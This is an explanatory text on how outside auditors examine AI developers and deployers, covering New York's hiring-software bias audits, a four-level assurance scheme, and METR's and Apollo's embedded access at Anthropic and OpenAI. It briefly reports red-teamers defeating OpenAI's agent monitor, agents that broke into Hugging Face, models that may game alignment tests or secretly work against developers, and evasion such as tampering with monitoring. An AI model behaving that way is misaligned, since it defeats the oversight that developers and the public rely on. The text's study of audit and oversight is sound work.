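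The rule that only a supervisor may order a suspension comes from the agency's own policy or from benefits law, and either could also require the agency to record her approval. A legislature could require every payment system to store the name of the official who approved a suspension, whether a person or an AI agent requested it. The law would not need to define an AI agent or wait for a logging standard. EU trade reports already contain a comparable field. Until such a rule exists, the best substitute is probably a tribunal that is willing to treat a suspension with no recorded approval as unapproved, since that gives the agency its own reason to keep the record.

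## How outside auditors examine AI systems and their developers

If the benefits agency's log has no place to record approvals, the agency may not notice until a claimant hires a lawyer. An outside auditor could find this gap sooner by asking for the approvals behind last month's suspensions. Some AI developers have begun to let outsiders run comparable checks on them, and New York City requires one kind of check by law. The results depend heavily on what the auditor sets out to test and how much the audited organisation controls what the auditor sees and publishes.

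### What an audit adds to a log

To audit the agency's suspensions, an outsider would need four things that a log doesn't provide:

- a claim to test, such as "supervisors approve every suspension before it takes effect"
- a criterion for judging it, such as the agency's policy and the number of exceptions that would make the claim false
- independent access, so that she chooses which suspensions to examine and can get the payment system's records herself
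- a published opinion, so that claimants and their lawyers can learn what she concluded

An audit can find that a claim lacks support even if every record behind it is genuine. In May 2026, METR published a review of the section of an Anthropic risk report that assessed the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence came from a survey about the use of Anthropic's model, which METR thought revealed little about overall risk because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

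An outsider can also test a safeguard directly. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. The system's logs would probably not have revealed these weaknesses, because a monitor does not record what it does not detect.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that employers use to screen job applicants and candidates for promotion. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer must commission an audit every year, post a summary on its website and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the software.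 Penalties start at $500, and the city has enforced the law since July 2023.

The audits measure differences between groups. Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women, the rates are 50% and 35%, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.70. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

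The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a figure of 0.70 and keep using the software. The ratio also doesn't show whether the software picks capable people, why it rejected a particular applicant, or which manager decided to rely on the result.

Few employers have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

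The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with nothing on its website may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules interpret this phrase narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or override the other factors. Each employer applies this test to itself, and outsiders cannot see the result.

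The compliance rate therefore can't be determined from the websites alone. The 18 reports would amount to 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, but 18% if 100 did.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. The review called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance where the department had found one. The 17 are only potential violations, but the difference suggests that the department could check a company's website and miss problems that other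 officials noticed.

The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations on its own. It has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better complaint handling will have a limited effect, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

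A small change to the law would help more. The city could require every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no software the law covers. Posting neither would then be a violation in itself, and the city could investigate false statements.

### Four levels of assurance

Developers of the most advanced models make claims that are harder to test than a ratio of selection rates. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system for checking these claims. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards.

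Some proposals would have auditors examine a whole company, because a sound test of one part can give a false impression of the rest. For example, a company might protect its public service well but leave the model poorly guarded on an internal server. Anyone who stole the model could run it without the safeguards the auditor had tested.

Their four "AI Assurance Levels" describe how much confidence an audit can support:

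| Level | Time and main access | What the auditor can detect | What she can still miss | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, and written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
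| 2: moderate | Several months at least; partial access to the models' internal workings, samples of logs, safety documents, and interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; failure to follow policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 |
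| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They describe level 3 as at least very difficult today and level 4 as infeasible. The dates come from January 2026, and those for levels 3 and 4 assume that heavy investment starts soon. Both levels need a reliable account of how a company has used its computers, so that the auditor can tell whether it trained a model she has not seen. At level 4, the company's hardware would also have to produce proof of what it had run, and any later change to its logs would have to be detectable.

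They estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 would cost $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. A frontier developer could easily afford them. A benefits agency checking one supplier's agents probably couldn't, but it also doesn't need an audit that can rule out a secret training run.

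Brundage and colleagues give example conclusions that show how much the levels differ. At level 1, an auditor might report that in three weeks of testing she found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, she might confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. The level 1 conclusion depends on how thoroughly she tested, and under some professions' standards, such a limited exercise would not count as an audit.

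If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the missing information against it, as a court can when a record is missing. They also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. For a frequently updated AI system, that could happen within weeks.

Ajeya Cotra doubts that the field is ready for audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies do not make structured, standard claims about the danger of losing control of AI, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. Alignment tests are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but a developer can report good results without anyone knowing whether training taught the model to game the test. An auditor could confirm that the developer reported the results accurately and still learn little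 about the risk.

Her objection is strongest against an opinion that a model is safe and much weaker against an opinion about what a company did, because an auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to check whether managers followed the release procedure. The benefits agency's rule about approvals is also easy to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors at Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which would gain work if developers adopted its proposals. That is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, although people who have tried to audit developers are also well placed to know what access auditors need.

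### METR inside Anthropic

Until late 2026, developers could usually decide whether outsiders published their findings. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the resulting post (METR, 2026). Readers therefore could not know whether OpenAI would have approved an unfavourable post.

In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders also began testing too late. They often tested only a model's final version shortly before release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a much earlier stage of development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo concluded that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same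 access as its employees. METR made a similar proposal in October. Mother Jones quotes it as saying that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team this kind of access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions instead.

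Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the company's three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier.

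METR has already used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, so readers still have to take much on trust. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is credible, and almost unavoidable in a study of this question,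 because anything that shows how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a rival do the same.

Anthropic's power to redact may also be wider than early news coverage suggested. CNA and UA.News describe limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR's November reports state that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

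That table is more useful than an unexplained gap, but it can't replace the evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. Another expert who saw the same material might have reached a different conclusion, and nobody outside the two organisations can check.

### OpenAI's four assessors

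OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length, including these:

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour | Four months; OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may question |
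| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | Versions of the model from that run, with samples of its work and monitoring records | One training run; narrower than METR's October proposal |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
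| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by studying what happens inside the models | Internal workings of the models | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo can't publish information based on what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report it. If it finds no records and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can state that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

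OpenAI has some reason to want this rule, since an employee can be mistaken and readers would mistake a rumour in an auditor's report for a finding. The rule works badly when a company keeps poor records, because an employee's memory may then be the only evidence. Under the same terms, if three caseworkers told an auditor of the benefits agency that supervisors never open the files, the auditor could not publish this unless the agency agreed or the viewing records confirmed it.

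The next table compares the terms that matter most for independence, using METR's last review under Anthropic's older terms as a baseline. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes those older terms.

| | METR's review for Anthropic, older terms | METR inside Anthropic | Apollo inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
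| Who chooses the people? | No interviews; three METR authors read a report | Six METR employees, with whom Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | A team of six; OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may question |
| What can they see? | Anthropic's internal risk report | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, data and records for an agreed task |
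| Who can redact? | Anthropic, any part | Anthropic, any non-public information; METR can disclose that it did so | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Who can block publication? | Anthropic | Nobody at Anthropic | OpenAI can withhold the confirmation that Apollo may need to publish what employees said |

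Anthropic did not use its veto under the older terms and made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter their conclusions. A veto still affects what a reader can infer from published reviews, because a review the company blocked would not be published.

### The critics and the companies

Most critics of OpenAI's programme welcomed it but said it fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because outsiders learn from employees what they are missing. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

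In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed the three over some form of improper information sharing with outside safety researchers. Fair or not, the dismissals give other employees a reason to tell assessors less.

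For accountability, the most important objection in thezvi is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Auditors can check this kind of compliance with existing methods. Studying a model for signs of deception is valuable research, but the results will be harder to interpret.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company also says that its assessors get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code and unreleased versions of models. OpenAI supported outside assessment before the current dispute began. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that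 such assessment helps validate safety claims and protects against blind spots.

The complaints concern different assurance levels. Access to internal messages about safety belongs to level 3, which Brundage and colleagues thought at the start of the year would be at least very difficult to achieve, so its absence doesn't make the programme worthless. But level 2 includes interviews with staff across safety, security, policy and product teams. Letting an assessor question only people the company has approved falls short of that in an important respect, because those people may not include anyone who disagrees with the company's account. Altman also promised employee-like access, and OpenAI fell short of that promise by not giving access to Slack messages, whatever level such access belongs to.

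In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, a director at a security company, criticises Anthropic's arrangement, arguing that six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell notes that those banks get whole teams and decades of established procedure. Employee-level access also brings so many documents that six people will leave many unread, so a completely open company could still have problems that its auditors never find. Reading a random sample would at least let the six estimate how much they had missed, as METR did with the Hugging Face messages.

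### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who wants more work from a company has a reason to be lenient with it. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. New York's rules for bias audits exclude anyone who helped develop or use the software, or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the employer can still choose the auditor and pay the fee.

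METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating if any one developer stopped cooperating, but it would lose access to that developer's models. METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face report that concern about future invitations had affected some of its drafting.

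Goodfire is in a more awkward position, because a company that helps to debug a training run is partly judging its own work if it later reports on how well the training went. Goodfire's new role is much like contract work, according to thezvi, which also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing so much money is some evidence of independence, and Goodfire's researchers may do excellent work inside OpenAI.

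Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that people wait for a period before moving between a developer and its auditor. They also recommend standard terms, so that a developer can't shop around for the most agreeable auditor. OpenAI currently negotiates separate terms with each of its four auditors. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. They also propose a non-profit body to audit the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

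### The accord and the states

The main national commitment in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its own safety controls. According to the Associated Press, it also covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that the accord has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

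Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements differ greatly, but both could satisfy a pledge worded that way. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it cited the accord and did not mention Altman's promise of employee-like access, which would have been much harder to meet. If the accord specified what access an assessor must have and who may block a report, it would be harder for such different arrangements to satisfy it.

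State legislators have tried to regulate auditors. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register that AI auditors would have to join before carrying out audits required by state law. A register helps agencies hire auditors, but it does not oblige anyone to commission an audit. SB 813, introduced in California the same year, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. In its original form, it would also have given the developer of a certified model a defence against some claims for injury or damage. This defence would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification. It would also have let a general finding about a model count against a person claiming for a specific harm, even though the certifier had never examined that harm.

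### What a developer's audit tells the claimant

Suppose the developer of the model used in the benefits agents passes a level 2 audit. The auditor confirms that the developer tested the model for deceptive behaviour and followed its own release procedure. The agency sends the report to the claimant's lawyer, who finds nothing in it about payments, supervisors or what happened on 5 October.

Even a level 4 audit would not change this, because it examines the developer. The developer has no record of the supervisor's screen and may not know that the agency gave its agents power over payments. An auditor would have to test different claims at each organisation:

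| Organisation | Claim an auditor could test | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It followed its own safety procedure before releasing the model | What power each customer gives the model |
| Supplier | When it installed the agents, they could not suspend a payment without an approval | Whether the agency or a contractor later changed the permissions |
| Agency | A supervisor approved each suspension before it took effect | Whether each approval was right |

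All three audits could miss the connector in the earlier example. The developer doesn't know it exists, the supplier's auditor may test the agents' own accounts but not the connector's password, and the agency's auditor may assume that the supplier's auditor has tested it. Someone has to compare the audits' scopes and look for systems that none of them covers, and the agency is the natural choice because it chose to connect the parts.

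An audit of the agency can also fail to help the claimant if it reports only a total. If the auditor finds that 28 of 1,204 suspensions in September had no approval, she may publish a rate of 2.3% and recommend better controls, but the 28 people would still have to find out that they were affected. Her working papers contain their claim numbers, so her terms of engagement should require the agency to tell all 28 in writing what the audit found and to restore their payments while it reviews the decisions.
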